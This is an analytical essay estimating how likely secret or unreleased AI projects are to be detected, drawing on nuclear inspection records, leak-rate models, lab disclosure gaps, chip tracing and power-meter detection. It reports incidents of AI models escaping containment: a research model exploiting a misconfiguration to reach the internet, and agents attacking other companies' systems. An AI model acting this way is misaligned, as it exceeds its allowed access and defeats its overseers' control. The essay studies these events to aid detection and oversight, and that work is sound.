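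Companies tend to reveal their technologies sooner, because they want customers. Google used its first AI chips, called tensor processing units, in its data centres for more than a year before announcing them in May 2016. Apple worked on the iPhone for about two and a half years before unveiling it in January 2007. Companies wait longer when disclosure would hurt them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars containing software that cheated emissions tests in the United States for about six years. It admitted this in 2015, after researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' exhaust on the road.

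The delays in these cases range from one year to 27, and they vary widely within each class. Someone estimating the delay can justify nearly any figure in that range by choosing the class and deciding who has to find out before a programme counts as discovered.

### What nuclear inspectors found and missed

Famous cases are a poor sample. The best systematic record available covers nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists seven states that sought nuclear weapons after promising not to under the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia.

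Standard inspection agreements concentrated on sites that states had declared. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared site, but the inspection record elsewhere is poor. IAEA inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, weapons research in Yugoslavia, and South Korean purchases abroad. Some of the Iraqi work went on in buildings next to the ones they were inspecting. An early inspection exposed a problem only in North Korea, where it showed that the state had processed more plutonium than it admitted.

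Inspectors working under the standard agreements caught one of the seven programmes on this list (14%). All seven were detected when other means, such as spies, defectors and wars, are included. That 100% is worthless as an estimate of d, because a programme that nobody had ever detected could not be on the list.

Baker identifies four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The investigations in Iran, North Korea and Syria began mainly or entirely with tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, inspectors had extraordinary powers that the UN Security Council granted after the country's defeat. The IAEA's own procedures did not start any of the four investigations. Intelligence agencies can be slow even when they know whom to watch. The United States accused Russia of breaking a treaty about five years after Russia began developing a banned missile,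 although the missile may not have been identifiable as a violation until late in its testing.

The failure in Iraq led to a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any suspicious location. It has no known major failures, but it has hardly been tested, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued weapons while under it. Even with these powers, the IAEA often reaches no conclusion. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether undeclared activity was absent in 60 of the 132 states with both the Protocol and the earlier agreement.

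According to the National Academies, finished weapons are even harder to find than the plants that make them. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of warheads, few people need to visit it, and detectors can pick up radiation from even unshielded warheads only within about 100 metres. The National Academies conclude that the surest way to find such a store is through an insider, such as Mordechai Vanunu, the technician who described Israel's nuclear work. They add that a state can never be certain how much insiders have already revealed.

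South Africa's nuclear weapons programme shows how much doubt can remain even when a government cooperates with inspectors. The country built six bombs in the 1980s, dismantled them from 1990 and announced this in March 1993. Inspectors received the production records, went wherever they wanted and interviewed former staff. They could account for the highly enriched uranium to within 5% of the declared stock, or about 25 kilograms. That is close to the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one weapon.

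Baker acknowledges that well-kept secrets would be missing from the record but doubts that there are many. A bomb deters enemies and brings prestige only if others know about it, so states that build one have a reason to reveal it. New leaders also expose programmes that their predecessors hid. Both arguments are reasonable for nuclear weapons, though Israel and South Africa, two of the ten states that acquired them, did not promptly announce it.

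### Discovered secrets are the short ones

Any list of past secrets omits those that nobody has found, which distorts both the count and the average time to discovery. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, credits the philosopher David Coady with the point that nobody can cite an example of a secret that is still being kept, however many there are.

An invented case illustrates the size of the distortion. Suppose that secrets begin at a steady rate over 20 years, that each has the same chance of coming out every year, and that they last 20 years on average. The probability that a secret has come out u years after it began is 1 − exp(−u/20). The average of this probability over ages from zero to 20 is 1/e, or about 37%, so about 63% of the secrets are still unknown at the end of the period.

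The 37% that have come out are mostly the ones that came out quickly. A secret that began eight years ago can be on the list only if it lasted less than eight years. A delay of x years is possible only for secrets that began at least x years before the end, so with a period of T years and a true average of c, the apparent average is:

∫ x(T − x)exp(−x/c) dx / ∫ (T − x)exp(−x/c) dx, both from 0 to T

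With T and c both 20, this comes to 5.6 years, so a historian who averaged the known cases would conclude that secrets last about a quarter as long as they actually do.

Other true averages give surprisingly similar results over the same 20-year period:

| True average duration | Share discovered by the end | Apparent average duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 75% | 3.5 years |
| 20 years | 37% | 5.6 years |
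| 100 years | 9% | 6.4 years |

In this model, the apparent average time that secrets last can't exceed a third of the 20-year period, or 6.7 years, however well people keep them. It is therefore impossible to tell from an observed average of about six years whether secrets last decades or a century.

The two errors compound when someone uses the list to estimate how many secrets are still hidden. If one secret began each year for 20 years and 12.6 are still hidden at the end, the historian knows of the other 7.4. From these, the historian infers a creation rate of 0.37 a year and a duration of 5.6 years. Multiplying the two, as in the stock formula, gives about two hidden secrets, which is too low by a factor of six. Allison and Herzog's count of clandestine nuclear programmes has the same weakness.

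If a hidden AI was created exactly two years ago, a mean concealment time of 5.6 years implies a 30% chance that it would have become known by now. The true chance in this example is just under 10%.

The best remedy is to study secrets old enough that nearly all of them have come out, or to use archives and official admissions, which include secrets that nobody had discovered. GCHQ's cryptography is on the list only because GCHQ chose to reveal it. There is no similarly old group of cases for AI, because large AI models are recent, so any secret AI known today must have come out quickly.

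### Counting the people who could talk

Another approach is to estimate d from the number of people who know. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of this to test claims such as the supposed faking of the Moon landings. Each of N people has the same small probability p of leaking in a year, whether deliberately or by accident, and a single leak ends the secret. The chance φ that at least one person leaks in a year, and the chance L that the secret is out after t years, are:

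φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L = 1 − exp(−φt)

To find p, Grimes took three exposed scandals and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did:

| Scandal | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
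| Faulty forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest estimated leak rate throughout, to favour secrecy. At that rate, a constant team of 129,000, the peak size of the Manhattan Project, would have a 34% chance of exposure in the first year, 50% after 1.7 years and 71% after three, so three years without public exposure would be unlikely but not remarkable.

A team of 1,000, by contrast, has a 4% chance of exposure in ten years, and that chance would take about 170 years to reach 50%. Grimes writes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable", but at his preferred value of p this is true only if a 5% risk of exposure is intolerable. He used that limit to calculate that at most 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years.

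The formula also goes wrong for very large teams. Grimes uses φ, the probability that at least one person leaks in a year, as the expected number of leaks per year. Since φ can't exceed one, the formula never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, even for a million people who are each likely to leak. If we instead set the rate to N × p, the number of people times each person's yearly chance of leaking, and re-estimate p from PRISM in the same way, the first-year figure for 129,000 people rises from 34% to 39%. The change makes almost no difference for 1,000 people.

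Critics found another mathematical error within days. Grimes had tried to account for conspirators dying over time, but some of his curves showed the total chance of exposure falling in later years. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's site, nmrqip (2016) compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced φt with a sum over the changing yearly rates. The results for teams of constant size, including those above, did not change.

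The choice of data matters far more than this error. Robbins (2017) objects in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that Grimes drew a general law from three American cases and left out every secret that was kept. The journal's handling editor replied in the comments that three estimates of p were better than none, which is what existed before. That is true, but the three differ by a factor of 60. At the FBI's rate, a team of 1,000 has an 89% chance of exposure in ten years, compared with 4% at the PRISM rate.

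Restricting the sample to exposed cases makes p too high, because it ignores the people who stayed silent. Grimes concedes this is possible but thinks his inflated headcounts lower p by more. His figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the agency's entire staff, and Robbins suggests that the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, p was a hundred times as high, and a team of 1,000 who all knew the secret would have a 97% chance of exposure within ten years. An inflated headcount matters little if the user inflates N in the same proportion, because the result depends mostly on N × p. But it makes the result badly misleading for a small project whose members all know what they are building.

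Hagen disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that it was helping the National Security Agency to tap its network, and little happened. Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, who had worked for the agency, also tried to raise the alarm. Edward Snowden succeeded in 2013 because he had documents. In the Tuskegee case, officials had published results in medical journals for years, and Peter Buxtun complained repeatedly before the press took up the story in 1972. Leaks can therefore start long before somebody produces proof that people accept. Grimes measured the time until that proof appeared, which is the right quantity for the silence formula.

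The Tuskegee study began in 1932, but Grimes started his count in 1947, arguing that the study became unethical when penicillin offered a cure. Hagen rightly objects that the doctors were deceiving their patients from the start, and that how long a secret lasted doesn't depend on when it became wrong. Counting all 40 years lowers the Tuskegee estimate of p to 2.6 in a million. For a team of 1,000 over ten years, that reduces the chance of exposure from 4% to 2.6%, a small change compared with the 60-fold difference between the cases.

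A secret AI project with 1,000 informed staff that had run for two years would have a 0.8% chance of exposure at the PRISM rate and a 35% chance at the FBI rate. If no one had leaked, a 10% prior that the project exists would fall to 9.9% at the PRISM rate and 6.7% at the FBI rate. The absence of leaks is thus weak evidence against a project this young, unless people who build AI are much more likely to leak than the officials Grimes studied. It would be much stronger evidence against a project that had run for 20 years.

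### How well each class fits AI

Secret weapons programmes are the closest match for a state's secret AI project, which would also have security-cleared staff, public money and a strong reason to deceive other countries. The Manhattan Project and Biopreparat suggest that a state can hide the work of tens of thousands of people from the public for years, but that rivals learn a good deal about it earlier. The value of d should therefore be much lower if the question is what the public knows than if it is what a foreign spy agency knows.

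Baker's reassurance about nuclear secrets is less convincing for AI. States have reason to reveal a bomb because it works as a threat, but an AI that breaks codes is most useful while the enemy still trusts those codes, so its owners would have the same reasons as GCHQ to keep it secret. AI also has no equivalent of nuclear inspectors. On the other hand, many states wanted the bomb and struggled to buy the materials, and anyone trying to overtake the leading AI companies would have to compete with them for chips and engineers.

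The National Academies' distinction between making weapons and storing them also applies well to AI. Training a large model requires a big industrial site, as does producing uranium for a bomb. The finished model is a set of numbers that fits on a few disks, which are at least as easy to hide as a warhead in a warehouse. Running the model for many users again requires a lot of equipment. A secret model is therefore most likely to be discovered during training or heavy use, and evidence about past nuclear plants is of little use for estimating the chance of detecting a stored copy.

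GCHQ's cryptography is a good precedent for a secret idea, such as a training method that makes AI much cheaper, because a handful of people can keep that sort of secret for decades. It is a poor precedent for a whole AI system if the system needs anything like the more than 100,000 processors that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. Outside researchers would also probably rediscover a secret AI method in less than the six years that GCHQ's lead lasted, because thousands of well-funded researchers now pursue the same goals in AI, whereas few people outside government worked on cryptography in 1970.

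Commercial technologies are the best comparison for an unreleased AI model, because the owner is usually a known company that hopes to sell it. The examples above were typically delayed by a year or two, and competition could shorten that. Volkswagen is a better comparison for an AI whose disclosure would bring a lawsuit or a ban. None of the three classes fits an unsupervised system, because every case involved people who knew the secret and chose to keep it. Grimes's model doesn't apply to such a system either, because the number of people who know about it may be zero.

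The choice of reference class affects the estimate less now than it will later. With an invented creation rate of 0.2 AIs a year, and creation possible for the past two years, a mean concealment time of one year, as for Google's chips, gives a 16% chance that at least one hidden AI exists. A mean of 15 years, as for the longer weapons programmes, gives 31%. In the long run, these mean concealment times would give 18% and 95%.

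The creation rate is harder to estimate from history. The seven states on Baker's list all failed to get a bomb while they were in the treaty, but the Manhattan Project, Biopreparat and GCHQ all produced what they set out to. People remember the last three because they succeeded. Estimating a rate for AI would require counting everyone who has secretly tried to get ahead of the public state of the art, including those who failed, and no such count exists. An estimate such as 2% to 10% a year would be a guess about the present, even if it came with a table of historical cases.

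## Models that laboratories have not released

Laboratories openly publish work done by models they have not released, so we hardly need historical cases to estimate whether such models exist. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published online 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a GPT model that it had never released. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers, with an unreleased version of the company's model Claude. Both dates come from Huxiu's *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026), a Chinese article on the two companies' internal models.

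Four days after Alpöge's announcement, Mills (2026) reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubt anyone can release them safely. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is not a denial that such models exist.

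Anonymous employees can exaggerate. A proof is much better evidence because other people can check it, and the team behind Lean, a program that verifies proofs, confirmed Alpöge's proof. But a proof doesn't show that the model that produced it is better at everything. Some of the model's advantage may come from extra computing time or better tools, just as a different set-up changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points.

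The probability that some laboratory has an unreleased model stronger than any public one in at least one important field is therefore about 99%. That figure is a judgement, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer it to 98% or 99.9%. The probability would be somewhat lower for a model that is stronger in every field, and far lower for one that surpasses people in virtually every field, since Mills also reports that the internal models have not yet reached that level.

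The probability stays high between releases because laboratories use their models before releasing them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. If each model is finished g months before its release and releases come r months apart, a laboratory has a finished but unreleased model for a fraction g/r of the time, or always once g reaches r. Faster releases raise this fraction unless the wait before each one also shrinks.

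Even a released model can have a stronger internal version. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) covers a briefing at which Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said that laboratories often run models without the safeguards that outsiders get. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude lacked its usual monitoring and classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) when it broke into three companies' systems during tests. A researcher inside a laboratory may get help with an attack that a customer would be refused. Chan added that published evaluations may not represent how laboratories use their models.

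### How long models stay internal

The clearest measured gap between the end of training and release is for an older model, GPT-4. It finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's documentation, and the company released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. For the models of 2025 and 2026, outsiders mostly know when a company disclosed a model, and seldom when the model first worked. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that the company would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

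On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had determined on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after that finding. Staff must have had a working version before 7 August to test it.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could be much faster than the textbook one, whose running time grows with the square of the list's length. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) overturned this assumption in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, using an algorithm that an internal Anthropic research model had discovered. Anthropic shared the algorithm with them in confidence in September, and they published on 5 October. The model's ability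 stayed private for at least five days, and possibly for much longer.

OpenAI paused training in September 2026 because one of its research models had exploited a misconfiguration to get limited internet access. On 26 September, Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reported the pause and placed the escape on the previous weekend, which fits a date of 20 September. A Reuters report on KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, prints "September 2", apparently by mistake. Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI published a fuller account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October.

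Google, by contrast, announced Gemini 4 Carbon before most people could use it. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, published on 28 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it Google's strongest model. Google first offered it to a subset of cyber defenders, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*. Thirteen days after the announcement, Google opened it to developers, companies, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

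| Model | Earliest known internal date | Public disclosure | General release | Time from existence to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Unknown | July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026, hacking ability flagged | 18 August 2026, hacking ability | 3 September 2026 | At least 11 days for this ability |
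| Anthropic's 3SUM model | September 2026, result shared | 5 October 2026 | Unknown | At least 5 days |
| OpenAI's model behind the pause | 20 September 2026, incident | By 26 September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown; up to 6 days from incident to disclosure |
| OpenAI's model behind the 722 manuscripts | Unknown | 6 October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Unknown | 28 October 2026 | 10 November 2026 | Unknown |
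| Claude version behind the Riemann proof | Unknown | 20 November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

The short intervals for 2026 measure only how soon a company spoke after a finding or an accident, and the model could have been months old by then. The table also omits any model that a company has never mentioned. One to seven months is a reasonable working range for the gap, but the upper end comes from a single case in 2023.

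The gap before release could now shrink or grow. Competition rewards early release, while the safety problems that Mills describes encourage delay. Some people at the companies want to use future leading models only internally and never release them.

### What a gap implies about hidden capability

A gap in months becomes a gap in ability once there is a rate of progress. IFP, a Washington think tank, cites data on the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. That length has been doubling roughly every seven months. If internal models follow the same trend, a model that is g months ahead can complete tasks longer by a factor of:

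2^(g / doubling time)

The last column below shows an invented case in which progress is twice as fast.

| Lead over the best public model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.05 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.35 times | 1.8 times |
| 7 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |

If the best public model could complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, an unreleased model three months ahead could complete tasks of about 22 hours, and one seven months ahead could complete tasks of 32 hours. Either lead would be useful, but neither would make the unreleased model different in kind from the public one.

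The lead must be measured against the best public model from any company. A laboratory that holds its model back for three months, but is two months behind a rival that has already released, is only one month ahead of what the public can buy. The calculation also assumes that release doesn't weaken a model and that software tasks are a fair measure of general ability. Progress may have been much faster in mathematics than in software, in which case the table understates what the models behind the autumn's proofs could do.

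If the claim that internal models are "far more powerful" means that they can complete tasks ten times as long as released models can, the formula implies a lead of 23 months at the seven-month doubling time, or nearly 12 months at the faster one. A lead of 23 months is hard to believe in a market where Google announced Carbon two weeks after its previous flagship. Either progress inside the laboratories has sped up, or the sources mean an advantage that is less than tenfold or limited to a few fields.

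Outsiders could miss a speed-up in AI progress because the public trend shows only what companies release. A constant delay before release shifts the trend to a later date without changing its slope, but a lengthening delay makes progress look slower than it is. For example, if the delay grows by one month every four months, the public sees only three months of internal progress in each four-month period. A public doubling time of seven months would then correspond to an internal one of 5.25 months.

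IFP notes that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own figures put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend. The lack of a speed-up in the results of released models is good evidence about those models, but weaker evidence about what happened inside the companies over the following months.

The amount of progress made during the gap matters more than the gap's length. If AI systems made research ten times as fast for three months, a laboratory would gain 30 months of ordinary progress, and its unreleased model could complete tasks about 20 times as long as its released model could.

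### What companies have to disclose

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Apollo Research, examines the rules for internal deployment, which it defines as making a system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". It reports that governance of internal deployment "appears absent" for highly advanced systems. The paper reviews more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release, and some explicitly included internal use, so the wording of the law was not the main obstacle to governing it.

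Stix and colleagues expected companies to use a growing number of systems only internally, possibly for the systems' whole working lives. They recommended that companies describe each system's abilities and safety measures to selected staff and government agencies before using it internally.

According to IFP, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the leading developers to publish risk management frameworks that cover models in internal use. Neither law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research, and neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and hacked other companies. Few rules of any kind require developers to publicly disclose the difference in performance between their internal and public models, which is the number outsiders most need to make an estimate.

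As of August 2026, Congress was considering stronger reporting duties for AI developers. The FRONTIER Act would require them to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require them to report any internal-only model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up AI research. Under a law like the AI Incident Reporting Act, the absence of a report would be much stronger evidence that no such model existed, at least for the officials who received the reports.

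### Rapid progress with few people informed

The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers how far a known company could advance its AI without telling anyone. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every interesting field. The post calls a secret one "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

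The post gives several motives for secrecy. A company has less reason to sell its best model if that model is most valuable as a researcher. Publicity could also spur rivals, attract foreign thieves, or lead a frightened government to shut down or nationalise the company. When the post appeared, companies "rarely" had internal models much better than their public ones. The post predicted that this might change, and it has if Mills's sources are right.

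The post argues that AI systems could do most of the work on a secret model, in response to the usual objection that hundreds of people would have to know about it. It describes a hypothetical secret military project whose leaders confine the staff for years, record every conversation and interrogate people regularly. These measures would be expensive and cruel with human workers, but they would cost little with AI workers, because a company can store all their inputs and outputs and erase their memories. A few senior scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. The company could move its junior researchers to other teams, so that outsiders wouldn't notice people leaving, and use AI to watch the remaining staff for signs of whistleblowing.

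Limiting how many people know about an unreleased model makes a leak much less likely if AI company staff talk freely, as they seem to. If 12 of Mills's sources came from a group of 6,000 informed employees (both figures are invented), then 0.2% of the group spoke for a single article. That is about eight times the highest yearly leak rate that Grimes estimated from past scandals. At 0.2% a year, the chance of a leak within six months is 63% if 1,000 people know about the model and 2% if 20 do.

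The post's weak point is its assumption that AI workers keep secrets, which rests on the claim that AI systems "are currently unable to leave their workplace". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left theirs and attacked Hugging Face, which exposed an unreleased model that the public might otherwise not have heard about. A company that relied on thousands of such workers would have less reason to fear leaks by humans, but the AI workers could themselves expose its unreleased models.

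Whistleblowers also have to be believed. The post argues that an employee who announced an intelligence explosion would probably not convince many people, since extravagant claims about AI are common. Commenters replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of the model doing research on its own, its research output or extensive internal correspondence. One added that a company could discredit real leaks in advance by regularly arranging fake ones. The author later became somewhat more optimistic about whistleblowers' chances. The mathematics of autumn 2026 supports that change, because an employee could release a proof of a famous conjecture, which others could check without trusting the employee. SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that an activity creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law, but rapid progress alone may do neither.

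Investors are a harder obstacle to secrecy. The post estimates the cost of an intelligence explosion at $70 million to $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as its main case. Private investors have paid for projects of that size, such as the $54 billion Gorgon gas development in Australia, but they knew what they were funding. A company could tell a few large investors in confidence, but more people would then know. It could also fund itself by selling weaker models, or by giving firms in fields such as quantitative finance limited access to the strong one. Self-funding is easier for a company with large revenues than for one that has to keep raising money.

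Selling weaker models also answers much of the objection about customers. The company would have to release its newest model if training required data from people using it, but it depends less on such data if the model learns mainly from automatically checked tasks such as mathematics and code. Customers would still leave for a clearly better rival model, so the company would have to keep its public models competitive, which is easy only if its secret lead is large.

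One commenter thought competition would prevent such a lead, because cheap models only slightly behind the best can do much of the same work. The best model's extra intelligence might then not earn enough to fund a secret programme. The author replied that perhaps three companies could attempt an intelligence explosion at once. Competition limits how long one company's secret matters, because a rival two months behind may soon announce the same abilities. It would help less if all the leading companies decided to stop releasing their best models, as some of their employees now propose.

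The post mentions another tactic, in which a company explains a missing release by saying that its model cheats too much and needs more work. This has become hard to assess because companies now cite safety as a reason for holding models back, and they would do so whether it was the whole truth or a cover story. The explanation has independent support, since OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

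Mills's sources described models that fall short of outperforming people in virtually every field. This is the most useful evidence on whether a secret intelligence explosion has already produced an AI that does. Suppose the prior probability of such an AI is 5%, and that sources would give this description 90% of the time if it didn't exist and 30% of the time if it did, because the few who knew might not talk. The likelihood ratio is then one third, and the probability falls to 1.7%. These inputs are invented, and the 30% is the least certain. The better AI workers are at replacing informed staff, the closer that figure gets to 90%, and the weaker the evidence from two dozen insiders becomes.

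## The traces a secret AI project would leave

Journalists, regulators and rivals watch the laboratories that hold unreleased models. Nobody outside a secret project knows to watch it, but the project still has to get chips, buildings, electricity and staff without outsiders learning what they are for. The probability of detecting it, d, depends on how much of each it needs and on whether anyone is looking.

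### Chips without a known owner

Very few companies can make the chips that train leading AI models, so the chips are easier to count than researchers or ideas. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from a world total of 20.2 million such chips. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of these to their owners. Another 1.12 million are in China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

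Smuggling probably explains a good part of the missing million. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips there with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock of AI computing power and a third of China's. Many of the smuggled chips were newer and faster than the H100, so the median corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips. If none of these are among the chips with known owners, they make up nearly half of the missing million.

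Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It added up the diversions alleged in court cases and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted the doubtful ones and scaled up the rest to account for undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each handles. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

That agreement is encouraging, but estimating the total from known cases requires a detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI's researchers assumed that reporters and investigators detect about 25% of diverted chips, with a range from 10% to 80% (a footnote puts the upper end at 60%). This is one of the few published estimates of how often anyone notices a secret purchase of AI chips, but the researchers based it partly on detection rates for other crimes, 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud.

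Chip smuggling also doesn't imply a secret AI project. Most smuggled chips are sold openly on a grey market, since selling them is legal inside China. A *New York Times* reporter found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock them, and one dealer described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips. Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips, which leaves roughly 119,000 H100-equivalents that buyers smuggled in themselves. Even if one owner held all of these, a secret project on the scale of a leading laboratory would need several times as many.

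OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra. If these were Nvidia B200s, the run used at least 225,000 H100-equivalents, based on the conversion of about 2.25 H100s per B200 in Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026). At the end of 2025, the AI company xAI had about as much computing power as the median estimate of the total that smugglers had moved to China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists xAI's Colossus site, with 200,000 chips, as the largest AI supercomputer known in March 2025. It also reports that the performance of the leading machine was growing 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the leader in December 2026 has about a million H100-equivalents.

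All the world's missing chips together would therefore roughly match one leading site. A group with a tenth of them would have less than half of what Astra's training probably used. Enough chips are missing for a secret project of the usual kind, but the project would need an improbably large share of them.

However, counting missing chips leaves a serious gap, because tracing a chip to its owner doesn't reveal what the owner does with it. If a government ran an undisclosed programme in one of its publicly known data centres, none of the programme's chips would be missing.

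### What satellites and power meters could find

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is what gives a large one away. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how well different methods work as a site gets smaller:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power draw | Satellite images | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, from large cooling plant on a small building | Visible, but similar to smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
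| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from a hospital, hotel or supermarket | Similar to many mid-sized businesses |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign | One of millions of similar customers |

These estimates apply to sites that nobody has tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. The 10 MW limit also comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites. In that analysis, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it.

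It is easier to find a data centre by satellite than to find out what it is used for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it omits many corporate and Chinese ones. If 1,000 buildings look as if they could house a secret project and one of them does, even a perfect satellite search would leave 1,000 candidates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that several organisations have monitored such sites by satellite, but that no public assessment of the method's benefits and limits was available.

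Parshall is much more hopeful about detecting small sites. A cluster of 16 H100s, with its cooling, draws about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less power at night. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load as steady as an AI cluster's. In a simulation of the whole American building stock, about 7.5 of 492,000 did.

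This conflicts with Koopmanschap and Barten's view that a steady 100 kW load would blend in with refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges. Parshall has the better evidence, because he measured how rare such loads are. But if 0.75% of the 492,000 buildings had steady loads, as in the measured sample, inspectors would have about 3,700 places to check instead of seven or eight. His analysis also leaves out sites that have a meter but no building, such as pumping stations.

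Utilities have found hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis farms were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year by the early 2010s, and Parshall estimates that each used 20 to 40 kW. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by over 80%.

Some sites would not stand out in the meter readings, so inspectors would have to visit. If k of M possible premises contain part of a project, the chance that n random visits find at least one is:

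1 − (1 − k/M)^n

In one of Parshall's cases, a project occupies about 130 of 235,000 possible sites. Inspectors making fewer than 3,000 visits a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the project's sites within two years, assuming they always recognise what is there. By comparison, American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. The more sites a project occupies, the more likely inspectors are to find one.

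Parshall assumes a treaty, a government that wants to find such sites, and electricity readings that the government can trust. His method could expose a private group inside the United States, but the public could not use it to find an American government project, and no one could use it to find a foreign state's project without that state's readings.

### What anyone has found so far

As with past weapons programmes, d can be far lower for the public than for a spy agency. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and news reports, and found about 500 AI supercomputers built since 2019. They estimate that these made up 10% to 20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. Epoch AI later catalogued large data centres, using permits and satellite images as well, and located 15% of the 20.2 million chips.

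Most of the capacity missing from the catalogues belongs to ordinary companies that don't publish a list of their machines, so the gap isn't evidence of a secret project. But because the catalogues miss so much, not finding a secret site in them is only weak evidence that none exists. Coverage is better for the biggest systems, and the dataset included about half of the machines behind the 25 largest known training runs. The chance that it would include the machines of a secret project of similar size is probably at most half, because the owners of the known machines had announced their models and often boasted about the hardware.

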